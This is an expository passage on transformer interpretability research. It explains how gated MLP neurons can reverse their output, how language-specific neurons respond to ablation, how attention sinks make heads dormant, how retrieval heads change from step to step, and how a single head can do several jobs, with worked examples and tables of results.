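| $w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x$ | Swish | $w_{\text{in}} \cdot x$ | Activation | Effect on the stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
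| 3 | 2.86 | 2 | 5.72 | adds $w_{\text{out}}$ strongly |
| 3 | 2.86 | −2 | −5.72 | subtracts $w_{\text{out}}$ strongly |
| −1 | −0.27 | 2 | −0.54 | subtracts $w_{\text{out}}$ weakly |
| −1 | −0.27 | −2 | 0.54 | adds $w_{\text{out}}$ weakly |
| −10 | about 0 | 2 or −2 | about 0 | almost none |

*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) compares the three weight vectors of every neuron in 12 models. In most neurons, $w_{\text{gate}}$ and $w_{\text{in}}$ are nearly perpendicular. If they pointed the same way, an open gate would always come with a positive second factor, and a strong activation could never be negative. Perpendicular vectors allow the sign to vary but don't guarantee it. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, yet both have a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with (1, 1). A neuron's two vectors can therefore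 be perpendicular and still detect the same concept, and Gerstner and Schütze found several neurons where this appears to happen.

One study examined individual neurons in OLMo-7B, using their weights and the passages that activated them most strongly in 20 million tokens of training text. The output vector of neuron 10972 in layer 30 points away from the token "when", so a negative activation promotes "when" and a positive one suppresses it. The neuron's gate opens if the model is not yet predicting "when". If the residual stream also contains time-related tokens, the activation is negative and the neuron promotes "when". Otherwise, the activation is positive and the neuron suppresses "when" further. The strongest negative activation was −6.14 and the strongest positive one was 2.67.

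Another neuron, 9634 in layer 31, often activates positively on punctuation before words such as "meanwhile" or "instead", where it suppresses "again". On tokens such as "once", where "again" is a plausible continuation, its activation is weakly negative and it promotes "again". The gate value is slightly below zero in these cases, as in the third row of the table. Gerstner and Schütze believe they are the first to show that negative Swish values can matter in this way.

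A neuron whose output reverses may still have a single function. For example, one short rule about time-related tokens describes both the positive and negative activations of the "when" neuron. The "again" neuron is harder to summarise because some of its negative activations had no obvious connection with "again".

It is also unclear how many neurons reverse their output to any important degree. In many of the case studies, one sign was much stronger than the other. For example, a neuron that promotes "well" ranged from −3.66 to 18.63. Gerstner and Schütze chose neurons they expected to be interpretable, all in the last few layers, and had not yet run ablations.

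#### Evidence that negative values matter

In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) ablated only the gate values of neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B, they selected the 1% of neurons in each layer whose gate values deviated most from a normal distribution. They set these neurons' negative gate values to zero and left the positive ones unchanged. As a control, they did the same to the neurons closest to a normal distribution, adding more of them until the model's overall performance fell by the same amount. In Llama, this took 40% of the neurons.

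Only the change to the selected 1% of neurons greatly reduced the models' ability to choose the grammatical sentence from a pair. On eight other benchmarks in Llama, this change raised the error rate by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 11 for the control. The negative gate values of these few neurons therefore matter especially for grammar. Setting a gate value to zero removes the neuron's output, so the main experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reversing that output. Additional controls by Kong and colleagues indicate that the gate value's sign matters as well as its size.

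A gated neuron may therefore need more than one description. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, write one description for a neuron's positive activations and another for its negative ones. They derive both from the weights, by splitting each input vector into directions that favour small groups of related tokens. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model judge compared these descriptions with others based on the neuron's strongest activations. On moderately strong activations, it preferred the new descriptions in 63–69% of cases. The comparison tests the whole method, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from treating the two signs separately.

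### Language-specific neurons in larger models

The language neurons that Gurnee and colleagues ablated one at a time had little effect in the largest Pythia model. Later researchers have mostly selected and ablated groups of neurons. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) covers 21 languages in four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and it selects neurons with a measure called language activation probability entropy. Let $p_\ell$ be the share of tokens in language $\ell$ on which a neuron is active. Dividing each $p_\ell$ by their sum gives proportions $q_\ell$, and the entropy is

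$$H = -\sum_\ell q_\ell \ln q_\ell$$

A neuron that is active in only one language has an entropy of 0. The entropy is 0.69 if the neuron is equally active in two languages and 3.04 if it is equally active in all 21. A neuron with low entropy is selective but may rarely fire. For example, a neuron that fires on 2% of German tokens and on nothing else has an entropy of 0, but it is not a context neuron.

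The selected neurons were concentrated in the later layers, and languages with non-Latin scripts had more specialised ones. Related languages shared some of their neurons. Increasing the activations of one language's neurons and suppressing another's could change the language a model answered in. As the researchers deactivated more of a language's neurons, the model fell back on other languages.

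#### What ablation does to each language

*How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?* (2025) distinguishes neurons specific to one language from "language-related" neurons, which several languages share. It measures the effect of deactivating them by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss and the usual metric in ablation studies. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 20 tokens. Deactivating the neurons specific to one language raised perplexity most in that language. Deactivating the shared neurons as well worsened performance in that language considerably more, with little effect on other languages. A model's ability in a language therefore depends on more than the neurons exclusive to it.

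Ablating other parts of a model has similar effects. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) selects individual weights by their importance in three languages. Zeroing the weights specific to one language caused more selective damage than zeroing those important to all three. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) ablates features, which a separate network extracts from the model's activations. Ablating the two features most specific to a language raised the loss mainly in that language. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several French features together damaged French more than their separate effects would suggest. If French neurons are similarly redundant, that would help explain why ablating one does so little in a larger model.

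Even if ablating a set of neurons harms only one language, those neurons may not represent the language itself, because texts in different languages also mention different places, people and customs. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) tried to separate culture from language by ablating culture-specific and language-specific neurons independently. Some neurons belonged to both groups. Neurons specific to a culture but not to a language accounted for about 76% of the rise in perplexity from ablating all the culture neurons, while ablating random neurons had a negligible effect. Much cultural knowledge is therefore separable from language. But a search that compares ordinary German and Japanese text, for example, could still mislabel neurons for German or Japanese subjects as language neurons.

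Testing in only one language can also make neurons look more specialised than they are. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) used only English prompts to find 3,000 neurons for each type of fact in a 7-billion-parameter model. Deactivating them also reduced accuracy on those facts in nearly all of the five other languages tested.

#### Do language neurons change what later layers do?

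If ablating a neuron selectively raises perplexity in one language, that is stronger evidence than the neuron being active only in that language, because it shows that the model's predictions in that language depend on the neuron. But the whole rise could come from the neuron's direct effect on the output, so perplexity alone can't show that a language neuron changes what later components do, the way neurons that silence attention heads do.

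*The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) provides the closest evidence in larger models. According to this hypothesis, multilingual models work out an answer in a shared internal representation, and certain neurons then move it into the output language's representation. Deactivating the 1,000 neurons most responsible for this second step in LLaMA3-8B often produced gibberish, but sometimes the model gave a coherent and relevant answer in another language, such as English. In Aya Expanse 8B, badly broken sentences were less common, but the answers contained many repetitions.

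Gibberish could result from almost any large ablation. The coherent answers are more informative because they evidently fit the question and only the language was wrong. The neurons could control the choice of language directly, by raising the logits of words in the output language, or indirectly, through later layers. The four runs that Quirke and colleagues used on L3N669 could help distinguish these routes. If the model still switched language when the later layers kept their activations from the intact run, the direct effect would be enough to explain the switch.

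## What turns an attention head on or off?

An attention head's weights add up to one, so it can't simply output zero when no earlier token is relevant. Trained models instead use an attention sink, an uninformative token that receives nearly all of a dormant head's weight. The sink is often the first token in the text, and the vector the head copies from it is close to zero. The head becomes active when its weight shifts from the sink to another token.

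### How another token takes the weight

Suppose a head compares the current position with five tokens. The sink scores 4 and the other four score 0. The softmax gives the sink a weight of

$$\frac{e^4}{e^4 + 4} = \frac{54.6}{58.6} \approx 0.93$$

If the score of one other token rises to 6, that token's weight becomes

$$\frac{e^6}{e^6 + e^4 + 3} = \frac{403.4}{461.0} \approx 0.875$$

and the sink keeps only 0.12. The effect on the head's output also depends on what the OV circuit copies. Suppose it produces a vector of length 1 from each ordinary token and of length 0.05 from the sink:

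| Sink's score | Best other score | Weight on the sink | Weight on the best other token | Length of the head's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 93% | 1.7% | at most 0.12 |
| 4 | 6 | 12% | 87.5% | 0.86 to 0.89 |
| 9 | 6 | 95% | 4.7% | at most 0.10 |

The sink's score therefore works like a threshold. A head becomes active when another token scores well above the sink. It can become dormant again if the sink's score rises while the other token's score stays the same, as in the last row.

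The threshold also depends on the length of the text. A sink with a score of 4 receives 93% of the weight when four other tokens score 0, but only 12% when 400 do. With 400 other tokens, it would need a score of about 8.6 to receive 93%.

### A head that is active on code and dormant on prose

In Llama 2-7B, the type of text can determine whether a head is dormant. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) examined head 25 in layer 16 (L16H25, counting from zero) on Wikipedia articles and on text from GitHub, a code-hosting site. The head put most of its attention on sinks in the Wikipedia samples but attended to other tokens in the GitHub samples. Setting its output to zero raised the model's loss considerably on GitHub text but hardly at all on Wikipedia.

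The attention weights suggest that the head was inactive on Wikipedia, and that later components were not just compensating for its ablation. They also support using zero as the replacement value, because a dormant head's output is already close to zero.

The comparison doesn't show what activates the head. Code differs from encyclopaedia articles in punctuation, indentation and repeated variable names, among other things, and any of these differences could produce the high scores. The rise in loss also doesn't show what the head contributes to predicting code.

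Guo and colleagues chose L16H25 because it was easy to interpret. They report that many other heads in the model also switch between the two states, but under less obvious conditions. L16H28 has the opposite pattern to L16H25 and is more active on Wikipedia than on GitHub. L16H20 is active on some inputs and dormant on others, with no visible difference between the two sources. Comparing broad types of text would therefore miss the switching in L16H20, and L16H25 would look more or less important in an average over mixed text depending on how much of the text was code.

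### Why training produces dormant heads

To find out how this behaviour develops, Guo and colleagues trained a transformer with one layer and one head on artificial sequences made from 64 characters. After most characters, the next one depended only on the current one, with probabilities estimated from Shakespeare. After a trigger character ("t", "e" or a space), the next character copied the one before the trigger.

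The trained model used its attention head to copy after triggers and its MLP layer to make its other predictions. Ablating the head made the model worse than chance after triggers but left its other predictions unchanged. Ablating the MLP layer made the other predictions almost as bad as chance, while copying remained much better than chance. The head attended to the preceding character when the current character was a trigger, and otherwise mostly to the start-of-sequence marker.

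After an ordinary character, the MLP layer already gives the right probabilities, so anything the head copies from earlier characters distorts them. A simplified version of the model shows how training removes the distortion. Let $\alpha$ be the sink's score, and let all $M$ earlier characters score 0. The head then adds this vector to the logits:

$$\frac{e^{\alpha}}{e^{\alpha}+M}\,\beta \;+\; \frac{1}{e^{\alpha}+M}\sum_k M_k\,\xi_k\,e_k$$

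Here $\beta$ is the vector copied from the sink, $M_k$ counts the occurrences of character $k$, $\xi_k$ is the amount by which copying $k$ raises its logit, and $e_k$ is the unit vector for $k$. The second term is the distortion, and a higher $\alpha$ shrinks it. If $\beta$ has the same value for every character, so that the sink itself causes no distortion, then after training time $t$

$$\alpha(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln t + \text{a bounded term}$$

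The weight on ordinary characters therefore falls roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$, where $t$ is training time. Training 100 times as long adds about 2.3 to the sink's score and cuts that weight to about a tenth of its earlier value.

A high sink score in turn affects $\beta$. When the sink has nearly all the weight, the head adds $\beta$ almost in full to the logits, so training pushes $\beta$ towards a vector with the same value for every character, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. If $\beta$ starts with random entries, this change typically divides its length by the square root of the vocabulary size, which is 8 for 64 characters. A smaller, more uniform $\beta$ means that attending to the sink distorts the predictions less, and more attention to the sink makes $\beta$ even more uniform. Guo and colleagues call this mutual reinforcement.

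Their proofs of these two effects each hold one of the quantities fixed. The theory also allows the model to settle into a stable state with low $\alpha$, but the trained models ended with high $\alpha$.

The researchers found more direct support for the softmax's role when they replaced it with ReLU, which doesn't require the weights to add up to one. The model still learned both tasks, but its attention to the opening marker did not grow and the vector copied from the marker did not shrink. Guo and colleagues report that Gu and colleagues (2024) found that replacing the softmax with a sigmoid function, which scores each token separately, can prevent sinks in language models with up to a billion parameters.

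Guo and colleagues also studied a larger model, OLMo-7B, using its saved checkpoints. In layer 24, the heads' average attention to sinks rose quickly to between 90% and 100%. Between steps 10,000 and 100,000, the gap between the sink's score and other scores widened while the vectors copied from the sinks shrank. This timing is consistent with the two changes reinforcing each other but doesn't prove it. It also remained unclear whether the gap grew logarithmically, as the theory predicts.

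Another test on OLMo examined the threshold. The researchers appended 128 random tokens, one at a time, to a short passage and recorded the attention scores each one gave to the earlier tokens. The sinks' scores varied much less than those of the other tokens. In that layer, at least, the sink's score was nearly independent of the current token, so whether a head became active depended mainly on how well another token matched.

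### What sets the sink's score in GPT-2

In GPT-2, part of the score is independent of the current token by construction. GPT-2 adds a learned constant vector, the query bias $b_Q$, when it computes what a head compares with earlier positions. Leaving out the terms that are equal for all earlier positions, which the softmax cancels, the score that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is

$$s_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, s_j \;+\; b_Q^{\top} W_K\, s_j$$

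The first term depends on both positions, but the second depends only on $j$, so the second raises or lowers the score of position $j$ equally for every later token. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) found that in the 124-million-parameter model, the second term is far larger for the first position than for any other.

They traced the difference to the vector that GPT-2 adds to each token to mark its position. The first MLP layer transforms the vector for position 1 into one with three entries that are each more than 15 standard deviations from the mean. In later layers, the heads' key weights $W_K$ turn these entries into a vector that points in much the same direction as the query bias, so the second term is large and positive for position 1.

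To test this account, the researchers changed one part of the pathway at a time. They used 300 passages of ordinary language, mathematics and code, each 40 tokens long. They measured how strongly tokens in the second half of each passage attended to the first position, averaged over all heads in layers 4 to 11 of 12.

| Intervention | Attention to the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 56.3% |
| Set the query bias to zero | 25.1% |
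| Give position 1 the position vector of position 2 | 1.7% |
| Swap the transformed position signals of positions 1 and 2 | 3.5% |
| Swap the raw position signals at the same point | 55.7% |
| Delete the first token's embedding but keep its position vector | 56.1% |
| Set the key weights for the three large entries to zero | 36.7% |
| Set the key weights for three random entries to zero | 56.3% |

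The first token is therefore a sink because of its position, regardless of which token it is. This pathway explains only part of the sink, since a substantial sink remains when the interventions remove the query bias or the three key-weight entries.

The account explains why GPT-2's heads have a strong default of attending to the first position, but not why a particular head departs from that default in a particular text. It also can't explain sinks in general. Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that many models without query biases still have sinks, as do transformers without MLP layers or without position signals. Training evidently produces sinks through different mechanisms, depending on the components available.

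They leave open why models benefit from sinks, but cite work that offers reasons. Barbero and colleagues (2025) propose that sinks keep attention from mixing too much information between tokens, and a 2026 paper by Ran-Milo argues that softmax transformers provably need sinks for certain tasks in which the model must respond only to a trigger. Both explanations are compatible with Guo and colleagues' view that a sink lets a head add nothing when its contribution would do harm. Some architectures have little or no sink, so researchers studying them would have to look for other signs that a head is dormant.

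### Neurons that switch heads off

A head can also become dormant because a neuron raises the sink's score. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues looked for such neurons in GPT-2 Medium. They first checked that attending to the first token would silence a head. For the median head, the vector copied from the first token was 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens, so moving all its attention there would reduce its output to about 5% of the usual length. The reduction is smaller in half of the heads, and some of these may not become fully dormant this way.

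The search used only the weights. A neuron in an earlier layer writes along its output vector $w$, and a later head uses the resulting stream to score the first token. With $w$ scaled to length 1 and $k_{\text{first}}$ for the head's key vector at the first token, each pair of neuron and head receives the score

$$h = w^{\top} W_Q^{\top} k_{\text{first}}$$

A positive $h$ means that the neuron's firing raises the head's score for the first token, which should make the head less active. A negative $h$ means the opposite. The formula ignores the neuron's effect on other tokens' scores. If the neuron raised all the scores equally, the attention weights would stay the same however large $h$ was.

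An experiment was therefore needed to show that the neurons change attention. Gurnee and colleagues used path ablation, which deletes a neuron's contribution from the input of one head and leaves it in place everywhere else. They deleted it only at the current position, and only for tokens in the second half of a text, because early tokens have few tokens to attend to besides the first.

The researchers tested how neuron 3594 in layer 4 affects head 0 in layer 5. Where the neuron was active, deleting its contribution reduced the head's attention to the first token and increased the norm of the head's output, so the neuron normally suppresses the head. The researchers give five more examples of neurons that activate or deactivate heads.

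In these cases, one component gates another through a path that researchers can follow in the weights, but Quirke and colleagues did not trace such a path for the German neuron. The path ablation measured only the head's attention and output, not how much the model's predictions depend on the gate. To describe the gate as a response to context, researchers would also need to know what kind of text activates the neuron.

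### How many heads are inactive?

Attention to the first token is a convenient sign of dormancy, but it can be misleading, because a model may use another token as its sink, or a head may spread its attention over several tokens and copy almost nothing from them. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang et al., 2025) compares six measures of inactivity. Two use the attention weights, two the length of the value vectors (which the head averages), and two the length of the head's output. Each measure also has a version that divides a head's score by the average for its layer, making 12 in total.

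The researchers applied the measures to 14 models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 families, with up to 14 billion parameters. For each question in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, they scored every head and set the outputs of the apparently inactive ones to zero, so the selected heads could differ between questions. They then increased the number of zeroed heads and recorded the largest share that kept accuracy within 1% of the intact model's. They repeated this on PIQA, which tests physical common sense, and WinoGrande, which tests what pronouns refer to.

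| Benchmark | Heads ablated using attention to the first token | Heads ablated using the best other measure |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.6% | 12.2% |
| PIQA | 10.0% | 21.4% |
| WinoGrande | 6.9% | 14.5% |

The right-hand column uses whichever of the other 11 measures worked best for each model, which gives it an advantage over a single measure. But one measure, the average length of a head's output relative to its layer, ranked among the top three on MMLU for 13 of the 14 models. The first-token measure worked worst for OLMo 2, whose heads often have a second sink. For the OLMo 2 model with the most training to follow instructions, it identified only 1.5% of heads as dispensable on MMLU, compared with 19.5% for the best alternative.

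"Inactive" may be too strong a word for many of these heads. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set thresholds that would select 15% of the heads in that OLMo 2 model. At those thresholds, the output measure included heads whose output was as much as 46% of the layer's average on MMLU, and the first-token measure included any head that gave the first token more than 7.7% of its attention on average. Some of the heads selected by each measure were therefore still contributing. The benchmarks show that the model could answer the questions without their contribution, perhaps because other heads provided the same information or because a multiple-choice answer doesn't reveal small changes in the probabilities.

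The percentages also don't measure how much heads depend on context. A head that is inactive on every question and a head that is inactive on only a few both count towards the average. With the output measure, the share of inactive heads in each layer was similar across the three benchmarks, but this doesn't show that the same heads were inactive in each.

A small test gives more direct evidence of switching. The researchers fed OLMo 2 increasingly long portions of three web texts, and the set of inactive heads changed as the text grew. The number of inactive heads fell steadily by the first-token measure, as one would expect when more tokens compete with the sink, but fluctuated before settling by the output measure.

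### Do models have a fixed set of retrieval heads?

Heads can switch on or off between one generated token and the next. Retrieval heads copy information from earlier in a long text into the model's answer. Wu and colleagues (2024) identified them by averaging over many examples of a task in which the model must find a short fact in a long, irrelevant document. They concluded that each model has a small, fixed set of such heads.

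Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, looked at single steps instead. Their needle was a random string of letters and digits, which no model could have memorised. At each generated token, a head scored 1 if its most-attended token was part of the needle and identical to the generated token, and 0 otherwise. A dormant head always scores 0, because it attends more to a sink than to the needle.

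The researchers compared the heads that scored 1 with the 20 heads that retrieved most often on average. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of heads that two sets share by the number in either set:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

| Model | Average number of active retrieval heads per step | Heads active at least once | Overlap with the fixed 20 | Overlap between successive steps |
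|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.0 | 238 of 1,024 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.7 | 149 of 672 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3 8B | 20.2 | 415 of 1,152 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.2 | 172 of 1,600 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Phi-4-mini | 6.1 | 176 of 768 | 0.18 | 0.51 |

The active heads change from step to step. Scoring each head as either 0 or 1 may exaggerate the change, since a slight shift in attention can move a head from 0 to 1. But the heads also varied in a second experiment, which used a continuous score, the share of a head's attention that falls on the relevant facts. That experiment used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require the model to combine several facts.

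The overlap with the fixed set is low partly because the sets differ in size. If 13 heads are active and all belong to the fixed 20, the Jaccard index is only 13/20, or 0.65. Since the two sets together contain at least 20 heads, an index of 0.35 means that they share at least seven. The same calculation for the other models shows that the fixed 20 include at least 46–67% of the heads active at an average step.

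When Lin and colleagues enlarged the fixed set for Llama 3.1 8B to 100 heads, the index fell to 0.12. This suggests that the active heads rotate within a larger fixed pool, although Lin and colleagues take it as evidence against that. With 13 active heads and a pool of 100, the index can't exceed 0.13 on average, so 0.12 is close to the maximum. Based on the more exact figures of 12.97 active heads and an index of 0.1236, at least 95% of the active heads were in the pool, provided that both averages cover the same steps. A fixed tenth of the model's heads therefore seems to do nearly all of the retrieval, with a changing selection active at any one time.

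#### What ablating the active heads shows

Lin and colleagues also tested whether the model needs the specific heads active at each step. They ran the step once to find these heads, discarded the generated token, and ran the step again with the heads ablated. They compared this with ablating the same average number of heads, chosen from the top of the fixed set or at random. In Llama 3.1 8B, ablating the currently active heads did by far the most damage, and the model almost never reproduced the needle. Ablating the fixed heads made it fail only in some conditions. The ranking was the same on HotpotQA.

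The comparison favours the active heads, because the researchers selected them for attending to the token that the model was about to produce. Ablating the same number of heads from the fixed set leaves some of the active ones in place. The needle task's scoring also magnifies small differences, because one wrong token makes the whole string count as wrong. If a needle had 20 tokens and the model got each one right with probability 0.9, it would reproduce the whole string only 12% of the time.

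In another test, the researchers ablated increasing numbers of the active heads. Other heads then began to retrieve. Once at least five active heads were ablated, these included an average of 4.5 to 7 of the fixed 20. This resembles the compensation that McGrath and colleagues found for whole layers, but it didn't preserve accuracy, which fell from 100% to zero by the time 20 heads were ablated. Members of the fixed set therefore can't fully replace the heads active at a given step, although this result doesn't rule out a larger fixed pool.

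To test how much is lost in practice by ignoring these changes, Lin and colleagues used five heads to choose which parts of a document the model could see when answering HotpotQA questions. They either kept the same five retrieval heads throughout or used a small network to predict the five best heads at each step. For Llama 3.1 8B, the F1 score for the answers was 0.56 with changing heads, 0.51 with fixed ones and 0.38 with five fixed heads chosen at random. Changing heads also did better in three of the other models, by less than 0.02, but in Llama 3.2 3B the fixed heads did better, scoring 0.54 to 0.50. Errors by the predicting network may have lowered the scores for changing heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, a fixed set chosen from averages provided most of the improvement over random heads, although it was a poor guide to which heads were active at a particular token.

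## Which attention heads do different jobs in different texts?

An active head can do different jobs in different texts. Researchers have described such heads in models ranging from a four-layer research model to Claude Haiku 3.5. For three of the four best-documented heads, ablation shows that the model relies on the head for more than one job. The evidence for the fourth comes from its attention patterns and activations.

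### How one head can hold two jobs

A head's QK circuit and OV circuit each amount to a single matrix, but a matrix can be a sum of simpler ones. The simplest is a rank-one term, which is a column vector multiplied by a row vector. Suppose that each of a head's two matrices has two such terms:

$$W_Q^{\top}W_K = q_1k_1^{\top} + q_2k_2^{\top}, \qquad W_OW_V = o_1v_1^{\top} + o_2v_2^{\top}$$

The score that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is then

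$$(q_1\cdot s_i)(k_1\cdot s_j) + (q_2\cdot s_i)(k_2\cdot s_j)$$

and what the head copies from position $j$ is

$$A_{ij}\left[(v_1\cdot s_j)\,o_1 + (v_2\cdot s_j)\,o_2\right]$$

In an invented example, the first job links a closing bracket to an opening bracket, and the second links a surname to a first name. The vector $q_1$ detects a closing bracket at the current position, and $k_1$ detects an opening bracket at an earlier one. In the same way, $q_2$ detects a surname at the current position, and $k_2$ detects a first name at an earlier one. A match gives a value of 3 at the current position and 2 at the earlier one.

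| Current token | Earlier token | First term | Second term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ")" | "(" | 3 × 2 | 0 × 0 | 6 |
| "Smith" | "Anna" | 0 × 0 | 3 × 2 | 6 |
| ")" | "Anna" | 3 × 0 | 0 × 2 | 0 |
| "Smith" | "(" | 0 × 2 | 3 × 0 | 0 |

A token with a score of 6 receives 99% of the attention if four other tokens score 0. Let $v_1$ give 1 for an opening bracket and $v_2$ give 1 for a first name. The head outputs $0.99\,o_1$ at the closing bracket and $0.99\,o_2$ at "Smith". The weights are the same, but each input uses only one term of each matrix. The last two rows show that the jobs don't interfere even when a text contains both brackets and names.

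The weights don't link the first QK term to the first OV term. The head writes $o_1$ because the token it attends to is an opening bracket. If both jobs led the head to attend to the same token, it would write in the same direction for both.

#### Polysemantic without superposition

Luger and colleagues argue that a head, unlike a neuron, can be polysemantic without superposition, and the example also shows why. Suppose $o_1$ and $o_2$ are perpendicular and have length 1. A later component that reads along $o_1$ receives 0.99 at the closing bracket and 0 at the surname, so this head's output alone is enough to distinguish the two jobs.

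Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 on both closing brackets and surnames. It adds the same vector $w$ to the stream each time, so its output alone doesn't distinguish brackets from surnames. A second neuron that fires on surnames and river names could separate them. The two neurons' activations would then be (1, 0) for a bracket, (1, 1) for a surname and (0, 1) for a river. Representing three features with two neurons in this way is called superposition.

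Real polysemantic heads may still have superposition. Luger and colleagues distinguish between heads with and without it. They suspect that some jobs are spread over several heads, but they know of no confirmed example in a real language model.

#### How many terms does a real head use?

An attention head's matrices can have as many rank-one terms as the head has dimensions, which is 64 in GPT-2 Small. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) split heads into these terms and looked for the smallest set that preserved the model's predictions on each of several standard tasks. Only a few terms in each head contributed much. In "name mover" heads, which copy a name from earlier in a sentence, they found several overlapping subfunctions along different terms. These subfunctions are all parts of one task, so the result shows that a head can perform several operations, but not that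 it switches between them in different texts.

*Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) explains that a head can recognise more things than it has terms if it recognises each one through a combination of a few terms, so the number of terms doesn't limit the number of jobs. The combinations would overlap, and later components might not be able to separate the jobs as cleanly as in the example.

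It is also hard to confirm what a given term in a real head does. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) gives theoretical and experimental reasons to expect the terms to align with features, but notes that nobody can show this conclusively for a feature without already knowing how the model represents it.

### Three jobs in a four-layer model

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a survey, cites head 1.4 (head 4 in layer 1) of a four-layer transformer as an example of a head whose function depends on context. The model has no MLP layers and was trained on web text and code. Researchers first noticed the head because it attended to the tokens just before the current one in one part of a prompt and performed induction in another part of the same prompt.

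To see what else the head did, researchers ran the model on 5,000 texts and collected about 5 million attention rows. A row contains the head's attention weights from one position to every position it can attend to. The researchers assigned a row to a simple behaviour if that behaviour accounted for at least 95% of the pattern. The most common behaviour was attending to the previous few tokens. The second most common was inactivity, in which the head attended to markers for the beginning or end of a text.

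Many rows fitted none of the categories, including about 87% of those for two common tokens, a line break followed by three spaces and a line break followed by seven spaces. In many of these rows, the head seemed to attend from an indented line to an earlier line with a larger indentation, a pattern the researchers had not defined in advance.

The researchers then tested three behaviours by writing prompt templates that resembled code in the training data. Each prompt had an obvious next token. At the position where the behaviour occurred, they redirected all of the head's attention to the first token of the text.

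| Behaviour | Prompts | Correct top predictions, intact | After redirection | Mean probability of the correct token, intact | After redirection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93% | 25% | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Attending to a larger indentation | 50 | 100% | 4% | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Attending to preceding tokens | 50 | 100% | 80% | 0.87 | 0.40 |

In the last row, the correct token's probability falls by more than half, but it starts so high that the token usually remains the top prediction. Redirecting the head's attention at other positions lowered the probability by less than 5 percentage points in the induction prompts and by negligible amounts in the others. The model therefore needs this head at the specific positions where it does each job. The intervention is also fairly natural, because the head often attends to the first token anyway.

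All three templates are code, so the head can change jobs without a change in the type of text. The current token partly explains the change. The third template's behaviour occurs at an opening bracket, whereas induction and indentation both occur at line breaks followed by spaces, so something earlier in the text must determine which of those two the head performs. The researchers couldn't explain how the head switches. They suggest that the model uses one head for many purposes because this saves parameters, but they did not test this.

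The templates were designed to bring out each behaviour, so the table doesn't show how much the head contributes in ordinary text. The head may also do more than three jobs, since a large share is unclassified, or fewer if some of the apparent jobs are versions of one another.

### A head that continues sequences and completes acronyms

The second example is the successor head, which is named for only one of its jobs. That job is to promote the next item in a sequence, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday" or "3" after "2". Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, found these heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

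The test for successor heads takes tokens from eight types of sequence and runs each one through the embedding, the first MLP layer, the head's OV circuit and the unembedding. A head passes the test for "Monday" if it gives "Tuesday" a higher logit than any other day. It counts as a successor head if it passes for more than half of the tokens. In Pythia 1.4B, L12H0 has the highest score, eight times that of the next-best head.

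This test can't reveal other jobs, because every token in it belongs to a sequence. Gould and colleagues therefore also ran the model on 128 random passages from the Pile, each 512 tokens long. At every position, they replaced the head's direct contribution to the output with its mean and recorded whether the loss rose. They sorted the cases in which the head had reduced the loss by looking at the next token and at the tokens that received most of the head's attention:

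| Job | Condition |
|---|---|
| Succession | The next token is the successor of one of the five most-attended tokens |
| Acronym | The next token is part of an acronym and ends with the first letter of the most-attended token |
| Greater-than | The next token comes later in a sequence than one of the five most-attended tokens, and the case does not count as succession |
| Copying | The next token has already occurred and is one of the five most-attended tokens |

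Succession accounted for 38.2% of the total reduction in loss, and acronyms, greater-than and copying together made up another third. The remaining 28.7% fitted none of these four jobs. In one acronym example, the head helped to predict "MT" after "Microsoft Test Manager (".

#### How the mix of jobs depends on the measurement

The shares change if the measurement includes the head's effects through later layers. Gould and colleagues repeated the analysis with several kinds of ablation. Resampling, in the first row below, replaces the head's output with its output on randomly chosen text.

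| Effect measured | Succession | Acronym | Greater-than | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, with resampling | 33% | 11% | 10% | 11% |
| Total, with the mean | 27% | 8.2% | 10% | 8.4% |
| Indirect, with the mean | 6.5% | 2.8% | 12% | 9.0% |

Gould and colleagues conclude that L12H0 continues sequences mainly by changing the output directly. Most of its benefit through later layers fits none of the four categories, so the four jobs don't fully describe what it does. The percentages in each row are shares of a different total.

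#### What selects the job

The current token alone can't determine which job the head does. The last token is an opening bracket both in the example above, where the head promotes part of an acronym, and in a passage that begins "(A) Colony formation and (", after which the head promotes "B". The earlier text must make the difference, presumably because the head attends to a word such as "Test" in the first case and to the list label "A" in the second.

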